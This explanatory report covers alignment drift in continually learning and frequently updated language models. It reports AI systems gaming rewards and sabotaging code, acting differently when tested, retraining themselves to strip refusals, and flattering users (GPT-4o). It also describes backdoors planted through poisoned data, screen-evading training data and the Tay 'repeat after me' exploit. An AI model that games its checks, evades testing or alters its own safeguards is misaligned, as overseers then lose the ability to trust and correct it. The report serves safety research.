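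Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Training one version of Llama 3 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak after only 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial task instructions, raised neutrality by just 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15.

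Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. The new model seems to have learned to do the same from ordinary conversations. A system that learns from its own conversation logs could likewise acquire views that nobody meant to teach it.

Preference optimisation usually changed stances less, although one method raised the probability of supporting action on climate change by 0.27. In standard data sets, the preferred and rejected answers often express nearly the same values, so training on them does little to change the model's values. When the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference optimisation did change the models' stances, and the size and direction of the change depended on the method.

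These results concern small models' opinions on public issues and do not cover initial training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that this earlier stage also matters, because a model may acquire behavioural tendencies from the many descriptions of misbehaving AI in its training text.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A model can also change in ways that have no obvious connection with its new training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found it under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards.

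Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the same code had little effect when the researchers presented it as educational. OpenAI researchers identified a pattern of activity inside a model that became stronger with misaligned behaviour. They could make the model less aligned by directly raising that activity, and more aligned by lowering it. This suggests that training on bad examples can strengthen a general character already present in the model, as well as teach it a particular bad habit.

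Pope's earlier comparison with lifetime learning suggested that training in one situation would mainly affect behavior in similar situations. Emergent misalignment is evidence against this, although the size of the effect varies greatly. In one set of nine open models, training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to only 0.68%.

In the experiment most relevant to continual learning, a model learned from its own attempts at programming. MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) took a model that had not yet had safety training, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own model training. The model learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. It also cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage code, including code for the researchers' own study.

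Further safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The experiment shows that reward from real work can produce broad misalignment, and that a later correction may work only in the situations it covers. It does not show how often a released model would discover ways to cheat, because the researchers had made cheating easier to learn by telling the model about it.

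### Harm that is hard to see in the data

Harmful lessons are not always visible, so a developer may not be able to remove them all before each update. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that examples with little effect by themselves can become harmful when a developer adds clean data.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they could carry faint traces of the instruction. The researchers then trained a second copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never on the comparison prompts. When they instead used 20 times as many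 of the German-speaking model's lists and none from the original model, the copy answered in German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so German could be linked to either one. Training tends to link it to the task, but clean examples of the same task rule out that link, leaving the name as the better explanation. The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger.

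In another of their experiments, on misalignment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant exploiting a grading rule after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7% of the time when it received the same instruction. When only 20% of the training examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate did not rise under an ordinary instruction to be helpful, so a test using only ordinary instructions would have missed the change.

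The models were small, and the researchers mixed the clean and poisoned data in the same training run. In continual learning, the clean data might arrive months after the poison, which might make the effect weaker or stronger. But the experiment shows that checking each batch separately can give false reassurance.

Even a check on the complete data set can miss a problem. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing an automatic screen similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the screen and eventually succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. An ordinary user could not practise this way, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The result is better evidence of what a determined attacker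 could do than of how much harmful data would get through by accident.

### Anchoring a model to its earlier behaviour

Since screening is imperfect, developers can also limit how far an update moves the model. This is anchoring. It combines two aims, fitting current preferences and staying close to earlier aligned behaviour, and it belongs to the family of penalty methods that Chen and colleagues call regularisation. In a standard version, which Bhatia and colleagues set out, training makes the following total as small as possible:

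−E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] + β × KL(*π*new ‖ *π*old).

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is a score for how well answer *y* to prompt *x* fits current preferences, and E is the average over prompts and answers. Because of the minus sign, better answers reduce the total. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the updated model's probabilities for different answers, *π*new, differ from those of the earlier version, *π*old, and is zero if the two match. β sets the weight given to this difference.

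A simplified example shows why β is hard to choose. Suppose a released model still refuses every question about the newly approved medicine from the earlier example, and never exaggerates its success in reports on its work. New training data would lead it to answer 100% of the medicine questions, as the developer wants, but also to exaggerate in 40% of its reports.

Let *d* be the percentage the new data favour for a behaviour and *a* the percentage in the anchor version. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, training minimises

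(*x* − *d*)² + β(*x* − *a*)²,

and the model ends up at

*x* = (*d* + β*a*)/(1 + β).

Both behaviours start at zero, so *a* is 0.

| β | Medicine questions answered | Reports exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (light penalty) | 91% | 36% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 9 (heavy penalty) | 10% | 4% |

With the heavy penalty, the model's reports stay fairly honest, but it still refuses most questions about the medicine, so the old mismatch returns. The light penalty corrects the refusals but allows most of the drift. If the developer can penalise the two behaviours separately, with β set to 0.1 for the medicine and 9 for honesty, the model answers 91% of the medicine questions and exaggerates in only 4% of its reports.

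The choice of anchor also matters when a model learns repeatedly. Suppose the developer applies the heavy penalty to ten updates but anchors each one to the version just before it. Each update then moves the model a tenth of the remaining distance towards the behaviour the data favour. After ten updates, the model exaggerates in 26% of its reports, compared with 4% if every update had been anchored to the released version. A series of small updates can therefore produce nearly as much drift as one careless update.

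*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) provides some evidence that a penalty can separate a narrow lesson from its side effects. General misalignment was easier for a model to learn from harmful data, and it fitted the data better, but with a KL penalty the model learned only the narrow behaviour. That behaviour was still bad, so the penalty stopped the lesson from spreading but did not correct it. A developer with good data would also want to prevent such side effects.

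### Repeated alignment training

Li and colleagues went further than a single penalty. Their method, LifeAlign, rehearses stored examples from earlier tasks and adjusts how strongly each example affects the model. If *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the model comes to favour the preferred answer, the loss for an example is

−(1 − *p*)² log *p*.

The term −log *p* is the usual loss, and (1 − *p*)² reduces it for examples the model has learned. The multiplier is 0.81 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.01 at *p* = 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on preferences the model has not learned or has started to lose.

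After each task, LifeAlign also compares the new weight changes with those from earlier tasks. It keeps the changes that point in new directions and halves those that overlap with earlier ones. Halving the overlap worked better than removing it or leaving it alone.

With both parts, the model's final average score was 37.7, close to the 38.0 it reached when trained on all six tasks together. Its backward transfer was slightly positive, at +0.9. With both parts removed, it lost 7.0 points on earlier tasks even with rehearsal, according to the other language model's ratings. The method protected another base model, Mistral, less completely, and its ratings on earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points.

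This is encouraging evidence that training on new preferences need not erase old ones. But backward transfer counts every loss on an earlier task as a failure, which suits a test in which all six sets of preferences remain valid. In the medicine example, though, the model should give up an old refusal. A method could score well on LifeAlign's tests and still be bad at abandoning outdated preferences.

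Another proposal is to repeat character training, which teaches a model the general values and manner its developer wants. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a model which updates its weights in use could receive a little of this training each day before it returns to work. This would regularly pull the model back towards the intended character, even if its job rewarded something else.

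Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of the company's tests for misbehaviour by agents. The model did better on that test but not on separate measures of misalignment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably improved behaviour more broadly, even though this material looked very different from the test. If developers repeat the narrower kind of training every day, the model might keep doing well on the test while its behaviour drifts in other situations.

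It is less clear how long the benefits last. In a later project, Anthropic used AI systems to automate research on alignment training and improved results on several tests, but did not check whether the gains survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly notes that most earlier research on emergent misalignment followed models as they went from aligned to misaligned, and largely did not explore whether they recover reliably or how repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery affect them. A continual learner with daily character training might go through many such cycles.

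### Measuring drift

Developers have to distinguish drift from chance, because language models often answer the same question differently and the AI judges that score their answers make mistakes. Kaplan calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model to reliably detect a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%.

Kaplan built a test whose results come with a margin of error. It includes 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests. A separate language model classifies the answers.

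Kaplan first tested each of the 40 versions of a model twice. Nothing had changed between the two tests, so any apparent drift was a false alarm. On the questions about self-interest, the difference was statistically significant for two versions, which is the number expected from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

This false-alarm rate is a bigger problem for a system that keeps learning. A developer who ran one test a week would get two or three false alarms a year even if the model never drifted. A stricter threshold would reduce them but miss more real changes. The smallest change Kaplan's test could reliably detect was already about 3 percentage points at best, and 6.5 to 11 points in other cases. A model that drifted by one point a week could pass every comparison with the previous week's version, so the developer also needs to compare it with the released version.

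To see how the test responded to real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The model can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with and without this reasoning. The table shows the change in how often the model gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

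| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model seemed almost unaffected until nine-tenths of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behaviour. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it did not appear to be planning misbehaviour and then concealing it. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may allow the original safety training to take effect again, or that training on answers without reasoning mainly changes how the model behaves when it does not reason.

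At the 75% level, about 256 tokens of reasoning removed roughly four-fifths of the drift. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to remove some, though that result is less certain. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore bring out drift that did not appear in earlier tests.

Harmful examples in the model's input had a very different effect from training on them. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, written as if the model had given the advice itself. The model's answers about self-interest did not become measurably worse, and it gave no harmful answers to the new medical questions it completed. However, it failed to finish 46 of 240 medical answers, compared with none after correct examples. This suggests that keeping bad records in persistent memory may be less dangerous than updating the weights on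 them, at least for this model. Notes about the model's own goals might have a stronger effect than medical advice.

Researchers can also look for drift by measuring patterns of activity inside the network that are linked to traits such as power-seeking. In Kaplan's experiment, these measurements changed even when reasoning kept the drift out of the answers, so they gave an earlier warning. But training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking measurement about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content, without making the model's answers about self-interest any less aligned. An internal change is therefore poor evidence of harm unless the developer compares it with the effect of similar, harmless training.

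AI judges can also mistake a change of style for misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model that was trained on fiction and then began to answer ordinary questions in a fictional style. A judge marked many of these answers as misaligned. The model had learned its new style too broadly, which is a real fault but not a change in its goals.

### Whether mismatch and drift trade off

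Developers can sometimes reduce mismatch without putting a model's existing values at risk. The defect-detection study notes that a new product adds something to inspect but need not change what earlier products look like, so a developer can often leave the old detectors fixed. Similarly, a coding model may need to learn a new software library without changing its attitude to honesty. Results from *ESCROW* and LifeAlign also show that better methods can improve retention without a matching loss in learning.

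Some trade-off remains, because an update can change behaviour the developer was not thinking about. Kaplan's correct medical advice contained nothing harmful, but training on it lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. A developer could have rehearsed refusals alongside the medical advice, but only after realising that training might weaken them. Separate penalties, like those in the medicine example, also require the developer to know which behaviour is at risk.

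The hardest cases are those where a value itself needs to change, because distance from the released version then no longer measures harm. Neither LifeAlign's tests nor Kaplan's combine a norm that should change with one that should stay the same, so they cannot measure how well a method would handle both.

Developers can probably reduce both mismatch and drift a good deal when a model is learning knowledge or skills and they know which values to protect. The evidence is much weaker for revising values and for learning over long periods. LifeAlign's sequence had only six tasks, and a system that updated itself daily would make six updates in less than a week.

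## Deployed systems and how they are checked

The company behind the coding tool Cursor can replace its model, Composer, several times a day with a version trained on users' reactions. The best-known chatbots change more slowly. Their weights stay fixed while people use them, and the developer replaces the whole model from time to time.

### How companies update their products

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the usual sequence as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. Anthropic or OpenAI may collect user feedback, but they save it for training a later version. The Initiative adds that companies disclose little about how often they make such updates.

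A model's name does not always show whether it has changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, all under the same name. Anthropic names its versions separately. In late 2026, its *Model deprecations* listed 16 active Claude models and the earliest date each might be retired. Those dates appear to fall a year after release. If so, Anthropic released five versions in its Opus line between February and September 2026, about one every eight weeks.

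Older versions are not available for long. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after the date in its full name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. It gives customers at least 60 days' notice and advises them to test the replacement on their own tasks well before the retirement date.

Some products add persistent memory to fixed weights. ChatGPT can recall a user's name from earlier chats, and several copies of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can share one file of notes.

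Composer goes further, because its weights change with use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs automatic tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. Daily Dose of Data Science dates this account to March 2026 and gives two examples of the responses Cursor uses: whether a user keeps an edit and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up.

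Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which reproduce a computer well but the person using it badly. Cursor trains on real users to remove that source of error. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat this training many times.

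Even Composer's weights do not change in the middle of a conversation. Each version is a frozen model that lasts a few hours.

### Versions as generations

A line of models that a developer replaces every eight weeks is more like a rapid succession of generations than one long-lived instinct. Turtle hatchlings will keep crawling towards street lamps until selection changes the species, which could take a very long time. A developer who finds a similar fault in a model can try to remove it from the next version.

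Suppose a model's training data end six months before its release. If a successor with equally fresh data arrives every two months and users switch at once, the knowledge they rely on is never more than eight months old. If no successor arrives for five years, that knowledge ends up five and a half years old. How badly a line of frozen models falls behind therefore depends on how fast the world changes compared with how often the developer replaces them. The same was true of Kozielska and Weissing's simulated populations, which coped without learning when changes were small and rare.

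The comparison with instinct has limits. Many generations of a model are in use at once, so a customer can stay with an old one for a year. Developers also decide what the next version will be like by choosing its training and the tests it must pass. These choices can go wrong, as selection did for the checkerspot butterflies, and a bad change reaches every user of the new version at once.

What happens to a model that nobody replaces depends on who runs it. A company that runs the model on its own computers will probably switch it off eventually. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of keeping old models available as the reason for retiring them. Anthropic has promised to preserve their weights, but researchers meanwhile lose access to models they might want to compare with newer ones.

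A model whose weights anyone can download has no such end date. An organisation can run its own copy for as long as it likes, but the copy will go out of date in the ways described earlier unless someone gives it newer information or replaces it.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on 23 March 2016. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter, including one that denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quotes the company's explanation that Tay was a "machine learning project" whose responses changed "as it learns". People have since described Tay as an AI that learned bigotry from its users.

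The evidence for that is thin. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reviewed the surviving messages and found that the worst of them had a simpler cause. Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Users of the message board 4chan had tried to provoke Tay for nearly six hours, without corrupting it, before someone discovered this. Instructions appeared on 4chan within minutes.

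The blog's author first wrote that Tay had absorbed and reused these phrases, but withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. If the withdrawal was right, the worst messages involved no learning. The command, probably a leftover from development, let strangers dictate what Tay said.

Users telling Tay to repeat text does not explain all of its replies. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a hostile reply about Caitlyn Jenner that nobody had told Tay to repeat. But Tay also called Jenner a hero, and it called feminism a "cult" and then declared its love of feminism. This doesn't look like a settled change of values. Such replies might have come from users or from the public data Microsoft had used to build the system. The blogger had no access to Tay's code, and nobody outside Microsoft can say how much Tay learned that day.

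A developer quoted in the blog offers an anecdote that may be a better example. A small chatbot turned racist a day or two after its launch, judging by the logs because of one abusive user. The developer left it running, and over several months it became much less racist as it learned from other people, though the racism never disappeared completely.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, is a far better documented case. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as pursuing people's approval, for example with answers that look better to them but aren't. GPT-4o flattered its users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

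OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as one for whether an answer is correct and another for whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

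Changes that look harmless can add up, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while two new signals each score the honest answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.8. Each new signal counts for a quarter of the total, and the main signal makes up the rest.

| Signals in use | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
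| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal and one new signal | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training still rewards the honest answer more than the flattering one when either new signal is added alone, but adding both reverses this. A developer who tested the changes separately would have had no warning.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the combined update gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

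The new version of GPT‑4o reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to overreliance on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

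The unwanted flattery arose between versions, so freezing each version's weights did not prevent it. Frozen models can still drift from one version to the next if developers train each on what users liked about the last. OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's saved memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

### Tricks that Composer learned

Composer has drifted in smaller ways. It reads files and runs commands by issuing requests called tool calls. Cursor used to discard any training example with an invalid call, so Composer was never penalized for one. Composer began producing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

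A later problem was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it had not written, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Such questions are often useful, but the reward did not limit them, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is more likely when a model learns from real use, because it can exploit any part of the system that turns behaviour into reward. They also think it is harder to hide, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users with work to do will complain, so each attempt becomes a bug report. This argument is persuasive for faults that annoy people, but less so for faults that please them, since the people who tried the flattering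 GPT-4o before its release liked it.

Drift can also start without the developer. In controlled experiments in September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* found that coding agents asked to fix faulty software sometimes retrained the model they ran on, which could remove its refusals.

These cases don't show how often updates go wrong, because the public hears about faults that are obvious and that the company chooses to explain. OpenAI withdrew one of several updates it released in a year, but a milder change of values in another might have gone unnoticed. Nobody publishes a count of updates that outsiders checked and found sound. The cases do show that drift can happen in products with many users, and that developers can sometimes reverse it within days.

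### Why testing assumes a fixed object

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malicious software, gives limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. If its weights are frozen, those results hold until the next version. The Initiative then imagines that the weights keep changing for six months.

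CodeBot works with security researchers who discuss flaws for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses their requests, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. Because satisfied users count as success, CodeBot gradually refuses fewer requests. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a test and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary requests. Its original test results are no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked it.

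The weakening refusals resemble the jellyfish's problem in the mathematical models. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object to a refusal are honest. If needlessly refusing an honest person does 1 unit of harm and helping a dishonest one does 100, refusing everyone does 95 units of harm and helping everyone does 500, so CodeBot should keep refusing. But user satisfaction reflects only the harm of refusing honest people, because the dishonest users' victims are not in the conversation to complain.

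Models that keep learning after release are difficult for governments as well as companies to check. A state institute that tests AI models receives one version and reports on it. If the model keeps learning, people will be using a version the institute did not test. If that version causes harm, investigators would have to work out whether the fault came from the original training, later learning or both.

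In the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan makes a similar argument about model cards, the documents in which developers publish test results. Chan compares them to nutrition labels, which are no use if the contents of the food keep changing. Current tests cost too much to repeat constantly, as does the training that gives models their values. Chan calculates that if every Fortune 500 company had its own model that updated each minute, there would be 720,000 new versions a day.

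Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a developer can repeat some tests with each update, but those tests are automatic. In April 2025 OpenAI's automatic tests missed the problem, while experts who had talked with the model at length sensed it. A company that updates every few hours has no time for experts to examine each version that way.

Repeating a test can also make it less reliable, because a model that learns from everything it encounters may learn to pass the test without becoming any safer. Chan therefore asks for tests that are fast, require few resources, and do not allow a model to adapt to them in this way.

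One candidate is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's answers stay the same when they should. If a model gives output *y* for input *x*, it should also give *y* for *f*(*x*), where *f* is a change that doesn't affect the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. This requirement would still hold if the laws changed between 2025 and 2030, so testers don't need to update the correct answers each time. The method would suit models whose values ought to change, such as the one that must stop refusing questions about a newly approved medicine. But it measures only consistency, so a model that flattered everyone equally would pass. Chan also suggests running classifiers that check a model's output while people use it, but notes that nobody has yet tried either method on continual learners and that both are probably insufficient.

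### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers of frozen models have what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls a last-mover advantage. They do safety training and testing after the rest of the model's training, and then the weights stop changing. A continual learner keeps changing as it learns from its work. Its developer can add more safety training later, but the model will then go on learning from its work.

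Continual learning also reduces developers' control over what a model knows. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as information useful for weapons, from the initial training data. A frozen model can still encounter such material in its input, but it can absorb only a limited amount that way. A continual learner could build up the missing knowledge over months.

Memory makes a model harder to test even if its weights never change. Before release, automated tools can test a model in thousands of invented situations. But after months of work, an agent's memory will contain long chains of events, each leading to the next, which are much harder to invent convincingly than unrelated notes. A developer could instead test copies of the working agent at intervals, which is expensive, or test it without realistic memories and hope that the results carry over. The essay is cautiously optimistic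 about this last option if the memory is readable and updates are tightly limited.

### Limits, readable memory, snapshots and rollback

Developers could set a limit on how far updates may move a model from the version that passed its tests. Under the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal, a model that moved too far would automatically go back for testing. Anchoring, which the previous section described, could help keep a model within the limit. Deciding what to measure is the hard part. A limit based on the automatic tests OpenAI had in April 2025 would have let the flattering version through.

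Researchers might instead measure the network itself. If they could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those after every update, which would be quicker than testing thousands of prompts and might give earlier warning. The Initiative concedes that the tools for this do not yet exist, because current methods describe a network at one moment and not how it changes. Kaplan's measurements changed a good deal even after harmless training, which suggests that false alarms would be common.

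If an agent's memory is readable text, a filter can examine what the agent has kept as well as what it saw, and people can delete the bad notes. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that if everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent could copy itself by copying them, without anyone having to steal the weights.

GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that readable notes may also be less effective, so a company that insists on readable memory may have to accept a weaker product. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, especially if readable memory is good enough for most office work. Competition could change that if openly available models without such limits are much more capable.

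A company could also let a model learn continually in private and release frozen snapshots of it. Each snapshot would go through the full tests before replacing the previous one, so the company could release snapshots only as fast as it could test them. Evaluators would again have the fixed model they need. But the tests would cover only the released snapshots, while the company's staff and perhaps a few partners used the model that was still learning.

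If a bad version passes the checks, the developer can restore an earlier one. OpenAI could do this quickly because it knew which version to restore. Between the start of that release and the first correction on Sunday night, a model updated on Cursor's schedule could have gone through about 15 versions, and the developer would have had to find which one introduced the problem. Detailed logs of what each update taught the model would help. Restoring the weights would not change any persistent memory, so the developer might also have to remove notes the bad version had written.

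### Correcting errors sooner

Continual learning could also make AI systems safer. When a model misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer now often adds a line to the system prompt and waits until the next version to fix the underlying fault. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a developer could promptly retrain a continual learner to handle the situation properly, and that this might be more reliable than changing its instructions. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest.

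Correcting a fault without waiting for the next version could spare many conversations. Suppose a fault spoils 10,000 conversations a day and takes three days to notice. If the correction then has to wait 60 days for the next version, the fault spoils 630,000 conversations. If the correction takes five hours, the total is about 32,000. Of these, 30,000 happen before anyone notices the fault, so once updates are fast enough, detecting faults sooner helps more than speeding up updates further.

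A mistaken correction would spread just as quickly, so whoever supplies the corrections must remain reliable. Users could correct ChatGPT through its thumbs-up buttons, and that feedback helped make GPT-4o worse. The essay also expresses doubt that a method good at teaching new skills will necessarily be good at teaching values.

Readers commenting on the essay raised two further possibilities. One is that an agent might gain control of its own reward and then correct itself by whatever standard it liked. The essay's reply was that continual learning does make this more likely, though a frozen model could also do it during training. The other possibility is more hopeful. An overseer that learned alongside the agent might keep up with it and stop it from exploiting the overseer's fixed biases. But if that overseer is an AI system, someone would have to check it for drift too.
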